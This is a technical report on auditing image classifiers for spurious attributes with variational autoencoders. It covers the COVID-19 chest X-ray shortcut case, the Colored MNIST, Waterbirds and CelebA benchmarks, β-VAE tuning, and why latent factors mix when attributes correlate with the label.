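# Auditing classifiers for spurious attributes with generative models: scoring latent factors against labels and predictions

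## Spurious attributes and the questions an audit asks

A spurious attribute is a property that correlates with the label in a dataset but is not part of what the classifier is meant to recognize. A classifier can reach high accuracy by using such a property, then fail on data where the correlation no longer holds. Some methods search for spurious attributes without a predefined list. They use a generative model (a model that learns to produce new examples like its training data) to separate the data into factors of variation. An auditor then checks which factors correlate with the label or change the classifier's output.

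Detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays is a well-documented case. Images of the new disease were scarce in 2020, and several research groups took their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset the same way, with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single US hospital and 408 positive ones from figures in scientific publications and from websites. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore tracked the diagnosis perfectly. In an account published by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek called this worst-case confounding, in which a system can "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease.

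One difference was the position of the chest. The shoulders tend to sit at the upper border in the positive images and slightly lower in the negative images. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) combined the same two collections in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*. They describe the difference as one of distance, saying that patients with COVID-19 appear closer to the scanner, while those without it appear further away, with black background visible above and below them.

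DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks on their dataset in the way earlier groups had. The networks performed well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The same loss appeared with simpler networks and in a stricter test that counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease in it.

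### Association, reliance and spuriousness

An auditor can ask three things about the position of the chest, and each calls for different evidence.

*Association* is a statistical link between a property $a$ and the label $y$ in a dataset. It exists when the distribution of $a$ differs between classes, $p(a \mid y=1) \neq p(a \mid y=0)$. An auditor can check for it using the data, without a classifier.

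*Reliance* concerns one given classifier $f$. It is the change in the classifier's output when the property alone changes:

$$f(x_{a \to a'}) - f(x),$$

where $x_{a \to a'}$ is the input $x$ with $a$ altered and everything else as it was. DeGrave and colleagues ran a test of this sort. They cut the shoulder region out of a negative X-ray, moved it to the top corners of the image, and saw the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rise by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. Pasting can leave visible seams, and a network might react to those, so they also moved 1,000 random patches of the same size to the same corners. The shoulders raised the output significantly more than the random patches did ($p = 0.005$).

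Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. A core feature is a property that should determine the label, such as clouding of the lungs when the task is to detect infection in an X-ray. Chest position is spurious in this task because no doctor would accept it as a sign of infection. A person's gender is spurious when the label is hair colour but core when the label is gender. Dataset statistics can't show whether an attribute is core or spurious, so the methods below rely on a human to judge that.

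In this report, a shortcut is a spurious attribute that a trained classifier relies on. Müller and colleagues instead use the word for the attribute in the dataset, whether or not any classifier relies on it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities work on the same problem under different names and seldom cite one another. One of those names, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

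The three questions can have different answers for the same attribute. A network that receives only greyscale images cannot rely on colour, even if colour closely follows the label in the dataset. A network from the X-ray study would still respond to shoulder position in a hospital where position is unrelated to diagnosis. Clouded lungs are associated with the label and may well affect the output, but that would not be a fault in the network.

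### Why ordinary checks miss shortcuts

Developers usually test a classifier on a random portion of the data held back from training. As Delzer and Bender point out, this portion contains the same spurious link as the rest, so a classifier that exploits the link scores well. If 95% of the water birds in a collection appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land, a classifier that uses only the background will score 95%.

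Testing on data from elsewhere is better but can also mislead. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patient position between positive and negative images recurred in the Spanish data. Networks could also tell a patient's sex from an X-ray in both datasets, which would help a classifier wherever men and women had different rates of infection. Some of the networks' performance on the Spanish data may therefore have come from shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues estimate that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

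If every image were annotated for the attribute, an auditor could compare the classifier's accuracy on images with and without it. Such annotations rarely exist, because someone has to suspect an attribute before recording it. An X-ray archive, for example, lists diagnoses but not the distance from the shoulders to the edge of the film. Annotating more than 112,000 images afterwards for every attribute that might matter is impractical.

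Heatmaps are the usual tool when annotations are missing. A heatmap scores each pixel by its contribution to the classifier's output and displays the scores as colours over the image. Heatmaps work well when an attribute occupies a specific part of the image. In the X-ray study, they highlighted the small letters that mark left and right, whose style differed between the two sources. In a well-known earlier case, a heatmap showed that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

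A heatmap highlights a region, but a region has many properties. Gender is spread over the whole face, so heat on the forehead and eyes would fit a classifier that uses gender, but it would equally fit one that uses age or make-up. In a coloured digit, the same pixels carry both shape and colour. Zoom level is harder still, because no pixel contains the size of an object. A map may mark the background around a small lemon, but a classifier that uses the colour of the table would produce much the same map. Sharpness and contrast have no location, and *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that both can be used as shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays. For chest position, the heatmaps did highlight the shoulders, but DeGrave and colleagues still had to guess that the shoulders' position mattered and then test this by moving them.

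One partial remedy is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes relevance maps for many images, from the deeper layers of the network if necessary, and clusters images with similar maps. Delzer and Bender explain that this can separate concepts that overlap in the image. In their experiments, though, SpRAy performed poorly on complex features and on datasets in which very few images break the spurious link.

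### What a generative model adds

A generative model lets an auditor change a property of an image and look at the result. Most of these audits use a model with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called its latent code, and a decoder, which turns such a code back into an image. Müller and colleagues work with colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers, and compress each one to 32 numbers or, for one dataset, to 10. Each number in the code is a latent factor. In a disentangled code, each factor controls only one property of the image. An auditor can then vary one factor in steps, hold the rest fixed, and decode each step. The resulting row of images, called a traversal, might show a face changing from male to female or a lemon growing larger in the frame. Neither property has to be tied to a particular region of the image.

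A latent code divides the differences between images into factors that an auditor can score and view one at a time. Some generative models don't provide such factors. DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. The altered images differed from the originals in the lungs, the letter markers and the borders, often in several of these at once, and the researchers had to tell disease from artefact by eye.

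The auditor trains the generative model on the dataset, without attribute annotations, and uses the encoder to obtain a code for every image. The auditor then scores each factor by how strongly it goes with the label. The simplest score is the absolute correlation between the two. The auditor renders traversals for the highest-scoring factors, and a person decides whether each shows a core feature or a spurious attribute. Müller and colleagues stop here, with a finding about the dataset. In all six of their datasets, the spurious attribute ranked among the top three factors. To reach a finding about a particular classifier, the auditor also changes the suspect factor alone and records what happens to that classifier's output.

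### Three benchmarks

Researchers test these methods on datasets whose spurious attribute they already know. Most papers use one or more of Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA.

**Colored MNIST** is based on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the first of its two versions in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each image's label with probability 25%, so a classifier that recognised every digit would score only 75%. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in another, and 10% in the test set. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but is usually wrong in the test set. A network with standard training scored 87.4% on the training sets and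 17.1% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test set.

A classifier need not rely much on an attribute that is only weakly associated with the label. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) varied how often colour and label agree in training. At 50% agreement, which makes colour useless, a standard network scored 73.8% on the shifted test data. The score fell only to 66.7% at 70% agreement, then to 27.3% at 90% and to zero at 100%. The drop is steep above 75% agreement, where colour predicts the label better than the digit does.

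The other version comes from Zhang and colleagues (2022) and has five groups, each with its own colour. When Müller and colleagues used it, 99.5% of the images had their group's colour and the rest had a random one. Colour almost determines the class in this setup, so it is much easier to find than in the red and green version. Results on "Colored MNIST" are hard to interpret without knowing which version a paper used.

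**Waterbirds** is also artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is water bird or land bird, and the spurious attribute is the background. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each type appear on the matching background. In the test set, each type appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the combinations that are rare in training have enough images to measure accuracy.

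**CelebA** contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, annotated for 40 facial attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used blond or dark hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. The link between the two occurs naturally in the dataset. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, under 1%, show blond men.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides failures on rare combinations, so papers on these benchmarks also report worst-group accuracy. A group is one combination of spurious attribute $a$ and label $y$, and the measure is the classifier's accuracy on the group it serves worst:

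$$\min_{(a,\,y)} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid a, y\big).$$

Two labels and two attribute values make four groups. The last column below gives the accuracy of a hypothetical Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background.

| Group | Share of that bird type in training | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 95% | 100% |
| Water bird on land | 5% (56 images) | 0% |
| Land bird on land | 95% | 100% |
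| Land bird on water | 5% | 0% |

Weighted by the make-up of the training data, this classifier has an average accuracy of 95%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Real networks fall in between. For networks with standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group correctly in training, so the failure showed only on new images. Pal and colleagues later reported similar gaps: 97.3% against 72.6% on Waterbirds and 95.6% against 47.2% on CelebA.

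Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how one trains the network. When Sagawa and colleagues kept the Waterbirds data and the standard objective but stopped training early, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 93.8%. The association between bird and background was identical in both runs, so a score computed from the dataset alone would have been the same for both networks.

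Worst-group accuracy is still indirect evidence of reliance, since a network may do badly on a group because it was trained on only 56 examples of it. Computing it also requires an annotation of the attribute for every test image, which an auditor facing a new dataset does not have.

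## Learning latent factors with a variational autoencoder

In most of these audits, the encoder and decoder are neural networks that form a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE adds noise to the code and penalises the information the code carries. With the right settings, this tends to encode different properties of the image in different latent factors. An ordinary autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds images, but its training doesn't favour one arrangement of the code over another.

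### From image to code and back

Each training image $x$ goes through three steps.

1. The encoder outputs two numbers for every latent factor $j$, a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. Together they define a bell curve of plausible values for that factor, called the posterior.
2. The program draws one value from each curve, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
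3. The decoder turns the drawn code $z$ into an image $\hat{x}$.

Writing the draw as a mean plus scaled noise keeps $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ inside an ordinary formula, so training can adjust the encoder by gradient descent even though the second step is random. The two networks train together to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]\;-\;\beta\sum_{j}\tfrac12\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big).$$

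The first part, the reconstruction term, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the random draws. If the decoder treats each pixel value as Gaussian with a fixed variance $s^2$, this term is the negative squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, divided by $2s^2$, up to a constant.

The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far the encoder's curve for factor $j$ lies from a standard curve of mean 0 and spread 1. This standard curve is called the prior and is the same for every image. If the encoder outputs the standard curve for every image, the term is zero and the factor contains only noise. If it outputs a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.2, the term is 2.25. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each factor as a noisy channel. The KL term, averaged over the dataset,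 is then an upper limit on the information the channel can pass to the decoder, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). To pass more information, the encoder has to move the means of different images further apart or narrow their spreads, and both raise the term.

The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that information. Kingma and Welling's original model has $\beta = 1$. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed larger values in *β-VAE*, and the resulting model is known as a β-VAE or Beta-VAE.

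### What happens when β exceeds 1

Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a single blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model with $\beta = 1$ spread the two coordinates over four factors, and a small step along one of them sometimes made the blob jump. The model with $\beta = 150$ used two factors, and small steps moved the blob slightly.

They argue that a heavy penalty makes the curves of different images overlap, so the decoder often receives a code that would fit another image just as well. The reconstruction is least affected when the overlapping images look alike, so similar images end up next to each other in the code. The whole arrangement could still be rotated, so this alone would not line the factors up with properties. They attribute the alignment to the encoder having a separate spread for each factor. Properties that matter more to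 the reconstruction justify a more precise code, and the encoder can give two properties different precision only by putting them in different factors.

If this is right, properties should enter the code in the order of their effect on the pixels. Burgess and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a set of white shapes on a black background. They gave a simplified model the true position, size, shape and rotation of each sprite, and let it learn how precisely to pass on each one while they raised its information capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats it passed on only position. It was also passing on size by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Shape came well after position and size, even though most people would probably name it first if asked to describe such an image.

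Higgins and colleagues measured the separation directly on a similar set of 737,280 shapes. They generated pairs of images that shared one property and differed at random in the rest, then trained a linear classifier to identify the shared property from the average differences between the codes. Its accuracy was 61.6% with $\beta = 1$ and 99.2% with $\beta = 4$. On CelebA, the model with $\beta = 1$ mixed head direction with expression and gender, while the model with $\beta = 250$ represented head direction in a separate factor. Another factor still combined age with gender, ranging from an elderly man to a younger woman.

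Raising $\beta$ helps only up to a point. If the penalty leaves the code too little capacity to represent each property of the images separately, the model encodes several in one factor, which entangles the factors again. The reconstructed images also become blurrier. Even at the best $\beta$, the factors are not guaranteed to match properties a person would recognise, and this problem gets worse when an attribute is correlated with the label.

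### The posterior mean as the factor's value

An auditor needs one number per image to score a factor, but the encoder outputs a probability distribution. Müller and colleagues use the distribution's mean, $\mu_j$, as do Pal and colleagues. The mean is the most probable value, and it is the same each time the image is encoded. A randomly drawn value would include noise unrelated to the image, which would weaken any correlation with the label. If noise makes up a tenth of the variance of the drawn values, a label correlation of 0.70 with the means drops to about 0.66. The noise is useful only during training, when it limits how much information the code can carry.

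### The 2023 set-up and its tuning rule

Müller and colleagues use a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, as their encoder. It is pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and they add two linear layers that output the means and the spreads. The decoder has five hidden layers. Only one dataset, Lemon Quality, has a 10-factor code; it contains 2,533 photographs for quality control. They ran everything on a single graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

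They also leave out data augmentation, which usually means randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring training images. Augmentation can destroy the attribute an auditor is looking for. In Lemon Quality, for example, bad lemons tend to appear in close-up and good ones from further away, and random zooming would weaken that link between distance and quality.

The same design works on sound once it is converted into an image. Müller and colleagues made spectrograms, which plot frequency against time, from 6,380 recordings in ASVspoof, a collection of genuine and synthetic speech.

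The remaining settings to choose are the number of factors and $\beta$. Several properties may have to share a factor if there are too few, and some factors go unused if there are too many. Müller and colleagues begin with 32 factors and $\beta = 1$ and compare each factor's variance across the dataset with the prior's variance of 1. An unused factor has a mean near zero for every image, so its mean barely varies. They reduce the number of factors until all are informative, then fix that number and look for the highest $\beta$ that keeps them all informative.

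| Dataset | Factors | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof | 32 | 1.25 |
| COVID-19 | 32 | 1.5 |
| Waterbirds | 32 | 1.75 |
| Colored MNIST | 32 | 2.5 |
| Lemon Quality | 10 | 3 |
| CelebA | 32 | 10 |

The variance rule needs neither labels nor attribute annotations, so an auditor can apply it to a new dataset. Higgins and colleagues chose $\beta$ either with their classifier test, which requires known properties, or by looking at traversals. But the variance rule checks only whether every factor is in use, so a factor that combines age and gender would pass.

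*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) tests more directly whether a factor is used, counting it as informative when its average KL term exceeds a threshold. This test, too, does not measure how many properties the factor contains. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), a survey, says that finding the $\beta$ that best balances reconstruction against separation is practically intractable.

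The values in the table do not carry over to other models, so an auditor with a different network has to tune $\beta$ again. Higgins and colleagues found that larger codes need a higher $\beta$, and they compare models by multiplying $\beta$ by the number of factors and dividing by the number of input values. For CelebA this gives 0.0065 in the 2023 set-up and 0.65 for the model with $\beta = 250$. Some of this hundredfold gap may come from how each team scaled the reconstruction error, since that changes what $\beta$ is weighed against.

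### Why small details may get no factor

The training objective does not include the label, so the autoencoder learns a factor for a property when doing so reduces reconstruction error, regardless of how well the property predicts the class. This is a serious weakness when the spurious attribute is small, because a small attribute contributes little to that error.

Suppose one class makes up half of a dataset, and all of its images, but no others, have a tag of 4 by 4 pixels in one corner. A classifier could identify that class perfectly from the tag alone. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the tag covers 16 of 16,384 pixels. If every pixel contributes equally to the squared reconstruction error, the tag accounts for just under 0.1% of it.

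Whether the tag gets a factor depends on how much the factor improves the reconstruction term and how much it increases the KL term. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the tag is white on a black corner, a decoder without a factor for the tag does best by making the corner mid-grey in every image. Each of the 48 values (16 pixels in three colours) is then off by 0.5, which gives a squared error of $48 \times 0.25 = 12$. With a decoder variance of $s^2 = 1$, removing this error improves the reconstruction term by 6 nats.

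For the cost, suppose the encoder places tagged images at $+0.95$ and untagged ones at $-0.95$, both with a spread of 0.32. The drawn values then fall on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. The KL term is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.9 + 0.1 - 1 - \ln 0.1) \approx 1.15 \text{ nats},$$

so the factor costs 1.15 at $\beta = 1$ and 11.5 at $\beta = 10$. The table compares the white tag with two other differences that also split the images in half.

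| Difference between the two halves | Numbers affected | Squared error without a factor | Saving (nats) | Worth 1.15 (β = 1)? | Worth 11.5 (β = 10)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White tag on black | 48 | 12 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
| Faint tag, brighter by a quarter of the range | 48 | 0.75 | 0.4 | No | No |
| Whole image brighter by 5% of the range | 49,152 | 30.7 | 15.4 | Yes | Yes |

The change in brightness is hard to see and may have nothing to do with the class, but encoding it reduces the loss more than twice as much as encoding the white tag does.

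A less precise code would incur a smaller penalty but also remove less error. In this example, a factor can lower the total loss only if the squared error it could remove is greater than $\beta$. The model might therefore keep a very noisy factor for the white tag at $\beta = 10$, but it keeps none for the faint tag at any $\beta$ of 1 or more. These cut-offs depend on the decoder variance. With $s^2 = 0.1$, all the reductions in reconstruction loss would be ten times larger, though their order would stay the same. The example also assumes that nothing else in the image indicates whether the tag is present. If a larger difference occurs together with the tag and already has a factor, the decoder can draw the tag from that factor with no added penalty, and the tag will appear in that factor's traversal.

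Higgins and colleagues report that a higher $\beta$ can remove factors "that correspond to only minor changes in pixel space". In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) trained a β-VAE as the vision system of a reinforcement-learning agent, and on some tasks the code dropped crucial information that took up few pixels.

The letter markers in the COVID-19 X-rays are a real shortcut of this kind. They were found with heatmaps, but Müller and colleagues report only the patient's position for that dataset. They name one attribute per dataset, so their model may have learned a factor for the markers that they did not discuss. An auditor who finds no factor for a small mark cannot conclude that the dataset has no such marks, and should also use heatmaps.

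### Training on the features of a pretrained network

One remedy is to compute the reconstruction error from the internal activations, or features, of a second, pretrained network instead of from pixels. In *DARLA*, Higgins and colleagues pass both the original and the rebuilt image through such a network and compare the features. *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) does the same with several layers of VGGNet, an image-recognition network that stays fixed during training. A small object's effect on the error then depends on how much it changes the features, and the decoder still produces images. But the reconstruction term is no longer the log-probability of an image, so $\beta$ now sets the relative weight of two different kinds of quantity, and the calculation in nats above no longer applies.

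In some experiments, Pal and colleagues train the VAE on image features instead of pixels, because the factors in photographs are hard to disentangle from raw pixels and an image decoder takes a lot of compute to train. A pretrained ResNet-50 turns each 224 by 224 photograph into 2,048 features, and a small VAE compresses these to 512 factors and reconstructs the features from them. The decoder needs only two fully connected layers. Pal and colleagues use $\beta = 2$ for every dataset without further tuning.

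Using features from a pretrained network instead of pixels helps mainly on harder images. The backgrounds in Waterbirds vary widely and fill most of the frame, so a few pixel-based factors capture them poorly. A pretrained network already condenses such scenes into features. Pal and colleagues' classifier did far better on the worst group of Waterbirds with features than with pixels, but the training data in the pixel experiments lacked the rare combinations, which may explain some of the difference.

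Changing a factor and decoding it now gives 2,048 altered features instead of an image, so the auditor can no longer see directly what the factor represents. The auditor can instead look at the real images with the lowest and highest values of the factor. Müller and colleagues use this as a second check on their traversals, and for Lemon Quality they show 27 images from each end. But real images differ in many ways at once, so the auditor has to guess which difference the factor represents. There are also 512 factors instead of 32, and any property that the pretrained network ignores will be missing from all of them.

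Pal and colleagues continue to train the pretrained network together with the VAE and the classifier, so the labels influence its features. This suits their goal of building a classifier that ignores shortcuts. In a dataset audit, it would make a high correlation between a latent factor and the labels harder to interpret, because training on the labels may have strengthened that correlation. An auditor can avoid this by freezing the pretrained network before training the VAE.

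## Whether factors separate when an attribute follows the label

A variational autoencoder's prior treats latent factors as independent, so knowing one does not help predict another. But an audit looks for properties that are not independent, because the core feature determines the label, and any attribute that follows the label therefore also follows the core feature. If a dataset had equal numbers of water birds and land birds, with 95% of each on the matching background, bird type and background would have a correlation of 0.9. The autoencoder might then put both into one factor, in which case an auditor could not change the background without also changing the bird.

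### Why the data alone cannot single out the right factors

Factors are not guaranteed to separate even when the properties are independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can find disentangled factors in arbitrary unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. For any set of independent factors, they construct a second set that mixes all the original factors and produces the same images.

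The simplest case has two factors. Suppose images of a disc vary only in size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ each have variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(\operatorname{Var} z_2-\operatorname{Var} z_1)=0$. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ fit the prior as well as $z_1$ and $z_2$ do. A decoder that rotates $u$ back to $z$ and then draws the disc produces the same images with the same probabilities as the original decoder, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. But raising $z_1$ changes only the size, while raising $u_1$ by 1 raises both size and brightness by 0.71.

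Locatello and colleagues extend the argument to other distributions by transforming each factor so that it is normally distributed, rotating the factors, and reversing the transformation. Infinitely many such rotations exist.

The theorem covers arbitrary datasets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally settle on the separated solution. The β-VAE gives each factor its own spread, which Burgess and colleagues credit with aligning factors with properties. This is the kind of assumption the theorem requires, but it may not suit a given dataset.

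To see how often separation works in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six variants of the VAE, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets of artificial images with known properties. The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in the separation scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. If an auditor trains only one model, how well its factors separate therefore depends partly on the seed.

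Training several models doesn't solve this, because the auditor has no good way to choose among them. Reconstruction error, the KL term and other quantities that need no annotations did not reliably identify the models that separated factors well. Settings that worked well on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time in a new run on the same dataset, but only 59.3% on a different one.

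Locatello and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty made the randomly drawn codes less correlated across factors but generally made the posterior means, which auditors use as factor values, more correlated. Müller and colleagues set $\beta$ as high as their variance rule allows, so several of their factors could score highly because of the same attribute. One variant, DIP-VAE-I, avoids this by penalising correlation between the means directly.

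### Why correlation favours mixed factors

Separated and mixed codes can fit the data equally well when the properties are independent, but the mixed code fits better when they are correlated. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that, for correlated properties, a model with an independent prior can reach the best possible likelihood only if its factors are entangled.

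Their example is foot length and body height. A model with a separate factor for each draws the two independently, so it generates many images of short people with very large feet. Giving probability to these images leaves less for the images that actually occur.

In their proof, the shortfall in average log-likelihood is the KL divergence between the true distribution of the properties and the distribution the model implies. A disentangled model implies a product of separate distributions, $q_1(c_1)\,q_2(c_2)$. The smallest possible shortfall is therefore the mutual information between the properties:

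$$\min_{q_1,q_2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(c_1,c_2)\,\|\,q_1(c_1)\,q_2(c_2)\big)=I(c_1;c_2).$$

The mutual information between two normally distributed properties with correlation $\rho$ is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.83 nats per image at $\rho=0.9$. For two equally common bird types that match their backgrounds 95% of the time, the mutual information between type and background is 0.49 nats per image.

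Half a nat is small next to the 6 nats that a factor for a white corner tag could save, so a strong visual difference may still get its own factor. But $\beta$ increases the penalty. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term is the information in the codes plus the distance between the distribution of all the codes and the prior. Separate factors for correlated properties increase that distance, and $\beta$ multiplies it. A higher $\beta$ can therefore help to separate independent properties while making correlated ones more likely to share a factor.

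### Experiments with correlated properties

Träuble and colleagues tested this on three collections of artificial images, where they controlled how often two properties occurred together. They put the two properties on a common scale and made a combination rarer the further apart its two values were, following a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, so a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. They used $\sigma$ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 of the properties' range, which give correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. They trained the same six VAE variants with six settings and five seeds each, or 180 models per dataset and strength. The whole study, including tests of remedies, used 4,260 models.

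To measure mixing, they trained decision trees to predict each property from the latent factors and recorded how much each factor contributed. Two properties have a high entanglement score if the same factors are important for predicting both.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
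| Rotation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two datasets, where even uncorrelated pairs had fairly high scores. Weak correlation did little harm. The standard separation scores average over all properties, and they were not enough to reveal the pair that was mixed. In an audit, that pair could be the core feature and the spurious attribute.

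In the best-separated of the Shapes3D models with strong correlation, traversals showed that one factor changed object size and viewing angle together, in the direction the training data varied most. A second factor changed them in opposite directions, mostly within the narrow range of mismatches in the data. Together the two factors still encoded both properties, and the model could reconstruct combinations that never occurred in training.

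The two mixed factors still contained the information about both properties, so a few annotations could separate the properties. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the mixed factors to the true properties, then replaced the factors with its predictions. With 100 annotated images, the score on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at $\sigma=0.2$ and from 0.26 to 0.10 at $\sigma=0.4$. Using 10,000 images helped little more. The correction failed in some cases, for instance when the mixture spread over more than two factors or when a property such as colour had no natural order.

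Their other remedy is to train on pairs of images that differ in one property, without recording which one. The model averages the codes of the factors that seem unchanged within a pair. This often gave perfect separation scores, however strong the correlation was. Neighbouring video frames can provide such pairs, but a collection of unrelated photographs usually can't.

The regression needs annotations of the attribute, so it cannot discover an attribute nobody has suspected. It can help once an auditor suspects from a traversal that a factor mixes two properties. In a dataset like Waterbirds, though, 100 random images would include only about five mismatches between bird and background, so the auditor would need to look for more.

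*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) instead relaxes the independence assumption, requiring only that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. Adding this requirement to existing methods improved separation by over 60% in relative terms on common benchmarks with correlated factors. Waterbirds meets the requirement because it contains all four combinations of bird and background. A dataset would fail it if every water bird were on water.

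### Independence given the attributes

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) argues that independence is the wrong goal for correlated properties, even when every image is annotated. If one factor gives the bird type exactly and another gives the background exactly, the factors are as correlated as the properties. Forcing the factors to be independent must therefore remove information about at least one property.

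They propose independence given the attributes. For factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ that represent attributes $s_1$ and $s_2$, they require

$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0.$$

Among images with a water background, for example, the bird factor must not help predict the background factor. The two factors can still be correlated across the whole dataset, but only as much as the attributes are.

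Funke and colleagues compared the two goals on a problem they could solve exactly, recovering two quantities with a correlation of 0.8 from noisy measurements. Ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the variance on data with the same correlation, but 87.6% when the quantities were uncorrelated, because it had used each measurement to help guess the other quantity. Requiring independent factors lowered these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%. Requiring independence given the attributes instead gave 90.9% in both cases.

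They saw a similar benefit on CelebA photographs selected so that most men smiled and most women did not. A standard network failed to recognise non-smiling men 49% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained with the new requirement. They did not use VAEs in these experiments because the VAE objective pushes all factors towards independence.

The method needs annotations of both attributes, but an audit has only the label, which would not be enough. Among images of water birds, a factor that carries only bird type is constant, so it is independent of every other factor, even if one of them mixes bird type and background.

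### Sparse autoencoders also mix features

Dropping the independent prior does not remove the problem. A sparse autoencoder has no such prior. For each input, it describes a network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large dictionary. Researchers use them mainly to find interpretable features in language models.

An atom can mix features when the dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows this with a single atom and two features, the second of which occurs only with the first. The lowest error comes from an atom that points between the first feature and the sum of the two, because reconstructing both features imperfectly gives less error than reconstructing one perfectly. In the same kind of artificial test, a dictionary with enough atoms learned the true features despite their correlation.

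Mixing can also occur when the dictionary is large enough but too few atoms are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active atoms recovered every feature. With five, it mixed correlated features and had a reconstruction error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary under the same limit. In a smaller test, an autoencoder that started with the correct dictionary moved away from it during training. Allowing too many active atoms also caused mixing, but left many atoms correct.

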